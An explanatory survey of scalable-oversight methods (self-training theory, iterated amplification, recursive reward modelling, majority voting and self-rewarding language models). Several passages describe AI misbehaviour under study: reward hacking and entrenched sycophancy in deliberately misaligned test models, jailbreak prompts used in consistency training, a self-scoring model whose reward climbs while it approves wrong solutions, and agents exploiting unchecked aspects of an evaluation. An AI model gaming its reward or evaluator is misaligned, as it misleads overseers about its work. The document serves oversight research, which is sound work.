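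The loop can even make such a cluster worse. Suppose the 50 thermal images of dogs closely resemble one another and the overseer mislabels 30 of them as wolves. The student then calls all 50 wolves, because that contradicts only 20 labels while calling them all dogs would contradict 30, and so it spoils 20 correct answers. If the overseer had mislabelled only 20, the same training would have corrected all of them.

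So it matters a great deal whether an overseer's mistakes are random or systematic. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) and *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) analyse students that start from noisy labels and retrain on their own predictions. The second paper assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, below one half. If an overseer had an independent 20% chance of mislabelling each photograph, its chance of getting most of the 50 thermal images wrong would be less than one in 100,000, but an overseer that has never seen a thermal image may well get them all wrong.

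Isolated groups are probably common. Amini and colleagues note that the usual cluster assumption in semi-supervised learning allows a class to form several separate groups, as long as each group belongs mostly to one class. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026), a language model labels some items in a graph, and a neural network trained on those labels adds pseudolabels for others. The labels for a class can be reliable in one region of the graph and unreliable in another, so a single confidence threshold for the whole class lets wrong pseudolabels spread through later rounds. A single correction for the whole graph lowered mean accuracy by 1.9 percentage points across five benchmarks, probably because it did too little for the hardest clusters. The proposed method decides where to add pseudolabels based on how reliable the original labels nearby are.

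A small isolated cluster does limited harm to average accuracy. Wei and colleagues prove a relaxed version of their theorem in which only sets of mistakes larger than a share q of the data need enough correctly labelled neighbours. Under this version, a consistent student has an error rate of at most 2q if it fits the pseudolabels as well as the true labels do. That bound would be good enough for sorting photographs, but it is less reassuring for a developer whose main worry is a rare kind of misbehaviour, because rare behaviour that resembles nothing else in the data forms an isolated cluster. Developers may be able to find such clusters, since Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that their related expansion properties can be checked on a finite sample.

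### How good the first classifier must be

For simpler data, *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives a proof that covers every round of self-training. The data has two equally common classes, each a spherical cloud of examples, with centres on opposite sides of the origin. The best possible classifier is a flat boundary halfway between the centres, though it still misclassifies some examples where the clouds overlap.

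Training starts from a flat boundary other than the best one. At each step, the current classifier labels a fresh batch of unlabelled examples, and training adjusts the boundary slightly to fit those labels. Frei and colleagues show that, on average, this turns the boundary towards the best one, provided the current error rate is below a constant. The boundary therefore never ends up further from the best one than it began, which keeps the error rate below the constant for the next step. The repeated version of Wei and colleagues' bound doesn't guarantee that each round meets the condition for the next.

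The student needs on the order of d/ε² unlabelled examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best possible error rate in d dimensions. If the centres are far enough apart, a number of true labels proportional to d is enough to train the first classifier regardless of ε, so higher final accuracy requires only more unlabelled data.

The constant is strict, though. It is

C = R²/(72 × L × U),

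where L depends on the loss function (1 for exponential loss, 2 for logistic loss) and the density of the cloud, projected onto any two dimensions, is at least 1/U within a distance R of its centre. For a standard Gaussian cloud, the most favourable choice of R gives C ≈ 0.0016 with exponential loss. The proof thus covers a first classifier that is wrong on at most about one example in 600, and if the classes overlap much, no classifier is that accurate. This is only what the proof needs, and self-training can work from far worse starting points.

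### Confidence thresholds and the gap between classes

*Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (Oymak and Gulcu, 2020) derives an exact formula for one round of self-training on two Gaussian classes in high dimensions. The student multiplies each example by its pseudolabel, +1 or −1, and averages the results to get a new direction for separating the classes. It can ignore examples within a threshold distance of the old boundary.

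Suppose each centre is at distance 1 from the origin, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.75, and the first classifier's direction has a correlation of 0.5 with the correct one. This classifier mislabels 25.2% of examples, while the best possible classifier mislabels 9.1%. With as many unlabelled examples as dimensions, the formula gives a student error rate of 19.3% after one round without a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 discards 41% of the examples and reduces the share of wrong pseudolabels from 25% to 15%, which lowers the student's error rate to 18.5%. With unlimited unlabelled data, the student's error rate is 12.3% without the threshold and 12.5% with it. The threshold removes wrong labels but also discards data, and in this example it helps only when data are scarce. Oymak and Gulcu likewise find that its benefit is most noticeable with fewer unlabelled examples.

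They also find in simulations that three rounds, each using a new batch of unlabelled examples, did noticeably better than twenty rounds on one batch. Repeated training on the same examples can lock the student into confirming its own labels, and new examples help it escape.

All this depends on a margin, meaning a gap between the classes. Oymak and Gulcu study a case where the two classes meet at the boundary and form a single cloud. There, a student that fits the pseudolabels by least squares, with no restriction on its weights, reproduces the overseer's boundary exactly, whatever the confidence threshold. When there is a gap and the overseer is good enough, one round of training brings the student's boundary much closer to the correct one, and the benefit grows exponentially as the noise shrinks relative to the gap.

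Penalising large weights, or stopping after one training step, produces some improvement even without a gap. Both turn the student towards the direction in which the data vary most, which in this model also separates the classes. In real data, the two directions may differ. In another of the paper's illustrations, a narrow gap separates the true classes from left to right, while a wider gap divides the data from top to bottom. A student that looks only for the widest gap finds the wrong division. Similarly, a pool of essays might divide more cleanly by length or subject than by quality, and a grader trained this way could then end up grading length.

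He, Yan and Tan (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Characterization of the Generalization Error for Iterative Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied how overlap between classes affects generalization error over repeated rounds. This error is the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on its training data. When two Gaussian classes overlap little, the error falls in the first few rounds and then levels off. When they overlap more than a critical amount, it grows with each round. The paper found the same pattern with pairs of image classes that were easy or hard to tell apart, and regularization, a penalty on the model's complexity, reduced the growth.

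### Neighbours for an essay, a proof or a plan

Wei and colleagues had photographs in mind, so applying their theorem to an overseer that judges text is an inference. The alterations to a text must preserve the correct judgment but also be large enough to link texts the overseer misjudges with texts it judges correctly, and these two requirements conflict.

In mathematical proofs, the choice of permitted alterations affects both μ and the expansion factor. Suppose two proofs are neighbours if they differ in one symbol. Changing a single "<" to ">" can ruin a valid proof, so nearly every valid proof has an invalid neighbour, μ is close to 1 and the bound is useless. If the permitted alterations are instead renaming variables and reordering independent steps, which preserve validity, μ is close to 0, but each proof neighbours only rewritten versions of itself. If the overseer misses a subtle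 error in one version, it probably misses it in all of them, and they form a small isolated cluster of wrong labels. With an expansion factor of 3.5 and μ at 0.001, the formula gives a floor of 1.4%. Broader alterations that raised the factor to 6 and μ to 0.02 would raise the floor to 8%.

The right alterations to an essay depend on what the overseer is judging. A paraphrase doesn't change whether the essay's claims are true, but it may well change how clear they are, so it can serve as a neighbour for a fact-checker but not for a judge of style. Plans are even harder, because a detail outside the plan can reverse the verdict. For example, deleting a backup is disastrous unless a second copy exists, yet the descriptions of the two situations may differ by only one word.

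Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest a wider choice of relations. Some alterations should leave the answer unchanged, while others should change it in a known way. For example, a model that accepts one statement should reject every statement that contradicts it. Such relations could link texts that look nothing alike. An overseer that accepts a proof of a theorem should reject every proof of its negation, so a mistake on one could conflict with correct judgments on the other. Pres and colleagues also want to combine consistency with a loss on true labels or rewards, to rule out trivial solutions such as giving every essay a B, which is perfectly consistent. Wei and colleagues' objective uses pseudolabels for this purpose, so its protection against trivial solutions is only as good as the overseer that made them.

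Experiments with language models have mostly used a simple kind of neighbour, the same prompt with and without an irrelevant addition. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to respond to a prompt containing a leading question or jailbreak text (wording meant to get around its safety training) as it would to the clean prompt. This made the model less likely to adopt a user's mistaken belief or comply with disguised harmful requests.

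Here the target is always the model's answer to the clean prompt, so other answers cannot outvote it when it is wrong. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small open models with four methods of this type on multiple-choice questions, some of which came with a suggested answer. The suggestion was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training questions. On 144 of those, the answer one of the models gave without the suggestion did not match it. One method used these answers as training targets, so it pushed the model away from the right answer. After training, correct suggestions had lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

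The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. Training always put it before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. A reader would see the two prompts as obvious neighbours, but the trained models treated them differently. Wei and colleagues' argument assumes that consistency carries over to neighbours the student has not seen, but much of it did not carry over here.

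The closest test of the isolated cluster in language models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency methods to 108 models they had trained to misbehave. The methods usually reduced reward hacking, which is scoring well on a test without doing the intended task, and broad misbehaviour caused by narrow harmful training. But they usually increased sycophancy, which here means confirming a user's wrong arithmetic answer. Only 12% to 42% of runs reduced it, depending on the method.

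Africa and Mani hypothesise that consistency suppresses faults that come and go when the prompt or sampling changes, and strengthens those that stay the same. The theory of expansion would predict this, since a model that agrees with the user however the question is worded makes the same mistake on all the neighbouring prompts. But in their follow-up tests, training the models on their own unselected answers accounted for much of the reduction in unstable faults, so agreement between neighbours doesn't explain all of it. Methods that selected or refined answers did contribute to the rise in sycophancy.

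## The case from divided work: many weak copies oversee one stronger model

The theorems about views and clusters leave the overseer's judgments unchanged and rely on the structure of the data to correct for their errors. Iterated amplification is meant to improve the judgments first. In the amplification step, a person divides a hard question among copies of the current model and combines their answers, so the team can answer questions that neither the person nor a single copy could answer alone. Distillation then trains the next model on the team's answers.

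### How each round builds on the last

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. It might take ten years to find out which is better. Without waiting, a person can ask one copy of the model which routes each design serves badly, another what construction would cost, and another what could go wrong. Each of these questions can be divided again. The person then weighs the answers, which requires value judgments such as which risks are acceptable. The hope is that the model learns those judgments along with the facts.

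In the notation of *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, where H is the person and A[n] is the model after n rounds, the procedure is

A[n + 1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])).

The first model, A[0], answers at random, so H gets no useful help and A[1] learns to answer only the questions H can answer alone. In the next round, H can delegate those questions to A[1] and attempt harder ones. If every question divides into ten, A[6] imitates a tree of delegation with 100,000 questions at the bottom, although H never used more than ten copies to answer a question.

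The overseer should stay ahead of the student because it is a team made up of a person and several copies of the current model. Christiano and colleagues point out that the team doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the student still has something to learn. The copies can work one after another if the task can't be done in parallel.

This puts the team ahead of the old model, but the new model may generalise beyond the answers it imitates. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the team also inspects the new model at intervals during training. This inspection probably works only when the gap in ability is small. In the numerical examples of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), chains of overseers succeeded less than 52% of the time against a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first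 overseer. In chess, the stronger player would expect to score about 91% at that gap.

### Five tasks with a program in place of the person

Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five algorithmic tasks. In one, a small neural network received a permutation, a rule that reorders 64 items, and had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. In another, it had to find the shortest path between two points in a graph.

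A hand-written program replaced the person. To find where an item lands after 12 applications, it queried the model for the item's position after 6, then queried it again starting from that position. For 13 applications, it applied the rule once more at the end. A second model learned to imitate the program's decisions, so the program had to make few of them.

The student never saw a correct answer to any of the harder questions, and it received no outside reward. This is the main difference from AlphaZero, the game-playing program, which also trains a network to imitate a slower and stronger process but can check its progress against who won the game. However, the student's training loop did have a steady supply of true facts, because it could ask "primitive questions", such as where the rule sends one particular item, and always get the correct answer.

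The model trained by amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of those answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 queries to the program, though it used about twice as much computation per question. So an overseer that can divide a task but can't solve it may still be able to teach it. But the program divided every question perfectly, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can do the same with real tasks.

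Accuracy fell slightly with depth. Questions about 32 to 63 applications of the rule sit five levels above the primitive ones. At each level, the team did slightly worse than the student did one level down, because the team needed several correct subanswers. The student then did slightly worse than the team it imitated. If each level required two subanswers and imitation added 1% errors, the error rate would grow from 1% at the first level to 28% at the fifth. The student's accuracy evidently fell much less than that, perhaps because a network can learn such exact tasks almost perfectly.

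Some of the divisions also included checks. In the shortest-path task, the program obtained two suggestions for the next point on the path and tested whether each was adjacent to the starting point. If both were, it used another query to find which was closer to the destination and chose that one. When results conflicted, it could return a question mark instead of an answer. Each helper copy was a running average of recent versions of the model, which seemed to make training more stable in early trials.

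### Training agents to evaluate other agents

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed a variant that trains evaluators, called recursive reward modelling. In reward modelling, a model learns from a person's feedback to score outcomes, and reinforcement learning then trains an agent to earn high scores. In the recursive version, the person trains agent A₁ this way unaided, then uses A₁ to help judge the work of A₂, and so on.

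Suppose a person wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading and judging every draft would take far too long, so earlier agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and the person can train an agent for each in the same way. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it, so agents trained on simple tasks can help train agents for more general ones.

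They compare the hierarchy to a logical formula. With one agent, the question is whether there is a proposal that the person accepts. With a second agent to assist, the question is whether there is a proposal that the person still accepts whatever the assistant finds. Each extra level adds another alternation between "there is" and "whatever", and nearly any statement that mathematicians care about has a finite number of these alternations.

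The divided evaluation has to cover every aspect of the work, because the agent seeks out whatever scores well. If nobody checks whether the novel copies passages from published books, copying becomes an easy way to improve the prose. A student that only imitates a team has less reason to exploit the omission. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for aspects it leaves out. They leave open whether the mistakes of Aₖ₋₁ lead to larger ones in Aₖ or training can dampen them. If training can keep the mistakes bounded, trust could extend by induction from the first agent to the last.

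### How errors multiply and how votes remove them

Dividing a question creates more chances for error. If a task needs ten subanswers, each 99% reliable, and one mistake spoils the result, the team fails 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the time. The failure rate may be higher when one subanswer feeds into the next. According to *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026), the test error of fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models can grow faster than linearly with the number of steps, sometimes exponentially.

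Christiano's proposed remedy is reliability amplification, which uses extra copies to make answers more dependable instead of more capable. In its simplest form, three copies answer the same question and the majority wins. If each is wrong with independent probability p, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³.

At p = 0.10 this is 0.028. Distillation will also add errors. If it adds 0.01 per round, the error rate goes from 0.10 to 0.038, then to 0.014, and settles near 0.01. Better voting can't lower it much further, because the remaining errors come almost entirely from imperfect imitation. A model that starts with an error rate above about 0.48 gets worse every round until it is always wrong.

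That calculation covers voting alone. Suppose each round also moves to harder questions that need ten subanswers, with three copies voting on each one. If the previous model's error rate is e, the next one's is

e′ = 1 − (1 − 3e² + 2e³)¹⁰ + 0.01,

capped at 1. The table starts from an error rate of 1% and compares this with a single copy per subanswer and with a majority of five.

| Round | One copy | Three copies | Five copies |
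|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 11% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 68% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 13 | 100% | 16% | 1.0% |
| 14 | 100% | 53% | 1.0% |

With three copies, the loop looks healthy for ten rounds and then collapses. When the error rate e is small, voting reduces it to about 3e², and the ten-way division raises that to about 30e². Adding the 0.01 from distillation always gives more than e, so the error rate keeps rising. It would settle if distillation added less than about 0.0085 per round. With five copies, voting reduces the error to about 10e³, and the loop tolerates a starting error rate of up to about 10%. A developer who measured only the first few rounds could easily mistake the three-copy loop (middle column) for the five-copy loop (last column).

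Voting also requires answers that can match. Three copies that add up a column of figures should agree if they are right, but three good plans for a transit system may have little in common. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one of the hundred at random. If the copies can't recognise each other's good answers, a vote cannot reduce the 1% risk. For such questions, Christiano proposes that the copies discuss their proposals and then vote for all those they approve of. This works only if sound copies can tell good proposals from bad ones at better than chance, and if a faulty copy isn't so much cleverer than the others that it can persuade them to approve a bad one.

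### Later tests on language models

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) has since demonstrated division with voting in language models. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. A model with a 1% error rate per move would fail, on average, after about a hundred.

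Their system, called MAKER, gave each move to a separate call of a language model, which saw only what it needed for that move. It sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p and there is one rival answer, the leader is correct with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote is correct 99% of the time, taking the majority of three votes would leave about 300 wrong moves in the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes gives about a one-in-three chance of solving it without an error, and requiring a lead of four raises that to about 99%. MAKER completed the task without an error, and relatively small models were enough.

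Meyerson and colleagues say this depends on each step being small enough that the model is likely to produce the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely. They also discarded badly formatted responses, on the theory that a model that got the format wrong may also have got the reasoning wrong, in a way that other samples might share. The division into moves was given in advance.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of a general pattern in which cross-checking subtasks lowers the error rate to a floor near zero, even through many levels. But its theory only covers checks that are sound whenever they give a verdict, so it doesn't apply to free-form debate between models, where messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

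MAKER tested division and voting but not distillation. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) tested distillation by retraining a model on its own answers to slightly harder problems, but it didn't divide those problems among copies. A small network first learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse, from two million correct examples. In each later round, it answered 50,000 sums with numbers one digit longer, then trained on those answers and all the earlier data. Eventually it could add 100-digit numbers with almost perfect accuracy.

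The network could do this because a model trained on sums of up to n digits often gets sums of n + 1 digits right. When it doesn't, errors accumulate. With multiplication and finding paths through mazes, the loop failed until Lee and colleagues filtered the answers by length or kept only those that won a majority vote among independently trained models. The voting method is close to reliability amplification, except that separate training should make the voters' mistakes less alike than those of exact copies. Lee and colleagues also made faster progress on several tasks when they started from pretrained Llama models.

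### Failures inserted on purpose

Reliability amplification may be unnecessary if distillation already filters out mistakes. *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* (Richard Möhn, 2020) tested this by making the overseer in Christiano and colleagues' system fail at chosen rates. The student became more reliable than the overseer it learned from. This fits Blum and Mitchell's theorem that a learner can recover the correct rule from labels with random mistakes.

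The evidence is thin. Möhn used a tiny model on easy tasks and called the other results either expected or spoiled by mistakes. Möhn planned to extend the project to reinforcement learning, where a student might look for the overseer's failures instead of averaging over them, but left the field before that stage.

### Errors that every copy shares

The arithmetic so far assumes that copies make independent mistakes, but copies of one model have the same weights. If every copy gets the same 5% of questions wrong, voting can't bring the error rate below 5%, however many copies vote. A task that needs ten correct subanswers then fails about 40% of the time.

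Voting can even raise the error rate. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time on average. If it has the same 10% chance of failing on every question, a majority vote of three copies lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If instead it is wrong two times out of three on the hardest 15% of questions and never wrong on the rest, the majority is wrong on 74% of the hard questions, and the overall error rate rises to 11%.

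When copies of a model divide up a question, an error they share looks like corroboration. Suppose the model believes that trams last twice as long as they do. The copies that estimate maintenance costs, replacement costs and the loan a city would need all rely on this belief, so the person sees three subanswers that fit together and support the tram. The next model learns the conclusion, and its copies start the next round with a mistaken view of what transit systems cost. The person could also introduce such an error, for example by relying on memories that the next model can't see, so that it attributes the decision to something else.

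Comparing many options makes a rare mistake more likely to matter. In 2018, Christiano held a contest, *Prize for probable problems*, for the best evidence that this approach was doomed. One contributor argued that amplification tends to turn into a search, in which the team repeatedly asks what an action would lead to and how good that would be. If the evaluator badly overrates one plan in 500 and the team compares 1,000 plans, there is an 86% chance that at least one is badly overrated, and the team will probably choose it.

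Christiano listed errors that amplification magnifies among the problems that might make it unworkable. The proposed solutions all try to expose shared errors. Developers can train the voters separately, as Lee and colleagues did, or train agents to look for each other's mistakes, as Leike and colleagues suggest. Christiano also hopes that a model that accepts correction will help people find its faults, though that is a claim about its goals. Each of these would catch some errors, but not those that the person, the voters and the critics all share.

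### Work that may not divide

The other main objection is that some thinking can't be split into small pieces. In the same contest, one participant asked about creative insight, where a solution comes to someone after months of thought. People can't see the search that produced it, so they can't write it down as subquestions. Christiano had already conceded part of this objection, saying that copying such expertise by imitation raises different problems from reinforcement learning and that he did not think all of them had clean answers.

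A stronger version concerns what the helpers understand. Suppose each helper works for a single day, long enough to learn some algebra but no calculus. Thousands of them could pass notes and carry out an advanced calculation without any of them knowing what it was for, so none would know to object if its purpose were harmful. Eric Langlois won $3,000 in the contest for a related point. Giving each helper only a small piece of the input makes it harder to manipulate any one of them, but the team might still be able to run any program described by a carefully designed input.

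Christiano and colleagues answer that organisations already accomplish things no member could alone, even though their members have rivalries and conflicting incentives. Copies trained only to solve their assigned problem needn't have either. They add that the trained student no longer divides the work. It learns to produce the team's answers and may find a quicker, more holistic way to do so. This is a good reply to the complaint that divided work is clumsy, but it doesn't help when the team can't produce the right answer, since the student then has no correct example to imitate. The two sides disagree about how much thinking can be divided, and results on a puzzle whose moves are listed in advance can't settle that.

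### Which conditions the scheme meets

The theorems on pseudolabels were not written for iterated amplification, so matching their conditions to it is an inference. Amplification may supply a form of the expansion that Balcan and colleagues require. Their two classifiers keep learning as long as there are examples that only one of them recognises, and amplification similarly continues as long as some questions slightly too hard for the model divide into questions it can answer. The permutation task has this property by construction, because any number of applications divides into two halves. For economic policy the property is an assumption, and if the questions that are too hard for the model don't divide this way, further rounds will not enable it to answer them.

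The scheme mostly assumes that the copies are independent. Copies that read different parts of a document have different evidence, which is a step towards two views. But Blum and Mitchell's views must each be sufficient to determine the answer, and a piece small enough to be safe from manipulation may be too small to judge from. The scheme also assumes that the error rate is low enough at the start. A simple vote tolerates any error rate below one half on each question, but the ten-way division with five voters needs a rate below about 10%.

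The theorems also mostly assume a fixed distribution of examples. Christiano and colleagues say that the training questions must cover every subquestion the team might ask. Their five tasks came with such a set of questions, but the designer of a practical system would have to build one and anticipate which subquestions will become worth asking as models improve.

Finally, the primitive questions served much the same purpose as the true labels that classical self-training keeps in its training set. The model could always get the correct result of one application of the rule, even when it was wrong about 63 applications. A team comparing transit systems would instead start from budgets, surveys and engineers' reports, and would have to decide which of those to believe.

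## The case from easy checking: a model that scores its own answers

Iterated amplification strengthens an overseer with extra copies and a way to divide the task. A self-rewarding model instead works alone, training on the answers it scores highest. This can help if the model judges answers better than it writes them, because its scores then contain information that its ordinary answers don't.

### Why checking can be easier than answering

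Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 works. Many other problems are also harder to solve than to check, including timetables, logic puzzles and mathematical proofs.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar asymmetry inside a language model. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Finding its most probable complete answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows a fast general method. But the model can quickly compute the probability of any complete answer it is given.

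A model that picks the most likely token at each step can miss its most probable complete answer. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.6 as the first token and B a probability of 0.4. A has three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 0.2. B has only one continuation, so that answer has a probability of 0.4, but the model never reaches it because it picks A first.

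Huang and colleagues describe the gain from self-training as computational, in that it makes the model's hidden knowledge easier to reach. Scoring can't give the model knowledge it lacks. As in amplification, the labels improve because the model uses more computation on them.

The argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why checking may be easier. Solutions to computational problems such as factoring are quick to test. With facts, recognising a name is often easier than recalling it. With aesthetic judgments, a reader can recognise a great play without being able to write one, but nobody can measure objectively whether the reader is right. An overseer that grades essays or plans relies heavily on this last kind of judgment.

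### Three models in a row

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on the open model Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They produced the first model, M₁, by training Llama on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model grade answers that people had already ranked, and kept the grades that agreed with the human ranking.

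Each later round had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each answer out of 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times and averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair, unless they tied.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained the next model on these pairs. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one while keeping the new model close to the old one.

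M₁ produced the 3,964 pairs used to train M₂, and M₂ produced the 6,942 pairs used to train M₃. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people did, and the average length of its answers.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
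| M₂ | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M₃ | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Yuan and colleagues hoped that better answers and better judgments would support each other, and the judge did improve along with the answers, although neither self-rewarding round included new examples of judging. But most of the judge's improvement came from examples based on human rankings, which had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% before the loop began. Two rounds of self-reward added only three points.

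The gain in answer quality is also hard to interpret, because the answers more than doubled in length and graders tend to favour long answers. When Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote them, they also preferred the later models, though long answers can impress people too.

The model improved least on tasks whose answers are easiest to check objectively. On a ten-point scale, its scores for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.8 to 4.2, while its scores for writing, the humanities and similar subjects rose from 8.6 to 9.1. On a separate set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. They expected the gains to level off, but did not test further rounds or safety.

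### Where the gains stopped

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, only the first model is trained directly to judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the model compares two of its own judgments of the same answer. The better judgment becomes a training example for the judge. To keep answers from growing longer, the method also picks the shortest answer among those scoring close to the highest.

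The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, won 22.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo after an adjustment for length. The table compares four rounds with and without the meta-judge. Both versions use the length control.

| Round | Self-rewarding | With a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The meta-judge helped, but it soon became biased toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. As a result, the judge's average score for answers by the starting model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although that model had not changed. This is a clear case of drift, because answers of the same quality now received higher scores. The higher scores also left little room to separate good answers from better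 ones. In addition, the meta-judge increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

Other experiments reached a limit even earlier. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a version of Llama-3-8B that judged its own answers won 20.3% of comparisons after one round, 21.8% after two and only 16.9% after three. The researchers had used the same prompts in every round and suspected that new ones would help. In Oymak and Gulcu's simulations, classifiers did improve more when each round used new examples.

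Later methods mostly address particular weaknesses of the scores. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) takes rejected answers from an earlier model, because an improved model tends to give all its own answers high scores. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of its reasoning, to address the poor results in mathematics. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains the model to make its score from the judging prompt agree with the score DPO implies, which is based on how far training has raised an answer's probability.

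With enough training, a model that scores its own answers can get worse while its scores keep rising. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model answered questions about its own solutions, and those answers determined its reward. Accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply as the reward kept climbing. The model's reasoning had become formulaic and had little to do with the task, but it still led the model to answer "yes" when evaluating wrong solutions.

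### Measuring what the scores are worth

A change in accuracy after training doesn't show whether the model's scores were any good, because training can also teach it to use the right format or write at the length a test favours. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, separate the two effects by measuring the scores before any training. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers that model f writes, and let f[g] be the same answers after a verifier g has filtered or reweighted them by its scores. The generation-verification gap is

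gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

For a model that scores itself, f and g are the same. If the student imitates the selected answers with an error of at most ε, its quality rises by at least the gap minus ε. The model's answers must also vary, since choosing among identical answers can't improve quality.

For example, suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time and, as a verifier, accepts 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 30 wrong ones, so 52% of the accepted answers are right and the gap is about 12 percentage points. If it accepted 80% of both kinds, the gap would be zero. For the gap to be positive, the verifier only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, which is the same condition that Blum and Mitchell's weak predictor had to meet (α + β below 1).

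Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the largest gain possible. A verifier that raises accuracy on a question from 40% to 52% achieves a fifth of the possible 60-point gain.

### How the gap varies with scale, task and round

Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and having a model check each answer once. The checks included a "Correct" or "Incorrect" label, a score with written reasoning, and a tournament between pairs of answers.

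On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from most kinds of check, even though they got some answers right. When scores were based on written reasoning, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because stronger models have fewer mistakes left to remove.

The pattern changes when one model checks another. The gap rises with the verifier's ability and falls with the generator's, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect. When a small model checked a larger one, the larger model's answers did not always improve. Applying this to a chain of oversight is an inference, but it is another reason to keep the overseer and student close in ability.

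The gain from selection also varied greatly by task. On trivia questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model was right 41% of the time, and selecting its answers by its own scores changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact can't do much to check it. The same model solved only 9% of small sudoku puzzles, but selection raised this to 26%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on sudoku, even though a person can easily check a completed puzzle, so selection helps only when the model itself can do the checking.

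When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in larger models as in smaller ones. The models became more likely to find a correct answer within a few attempts but less likely to find one within many. Rare correct answers had disappeared from their output, perhaps because the models couldn't recognise them.

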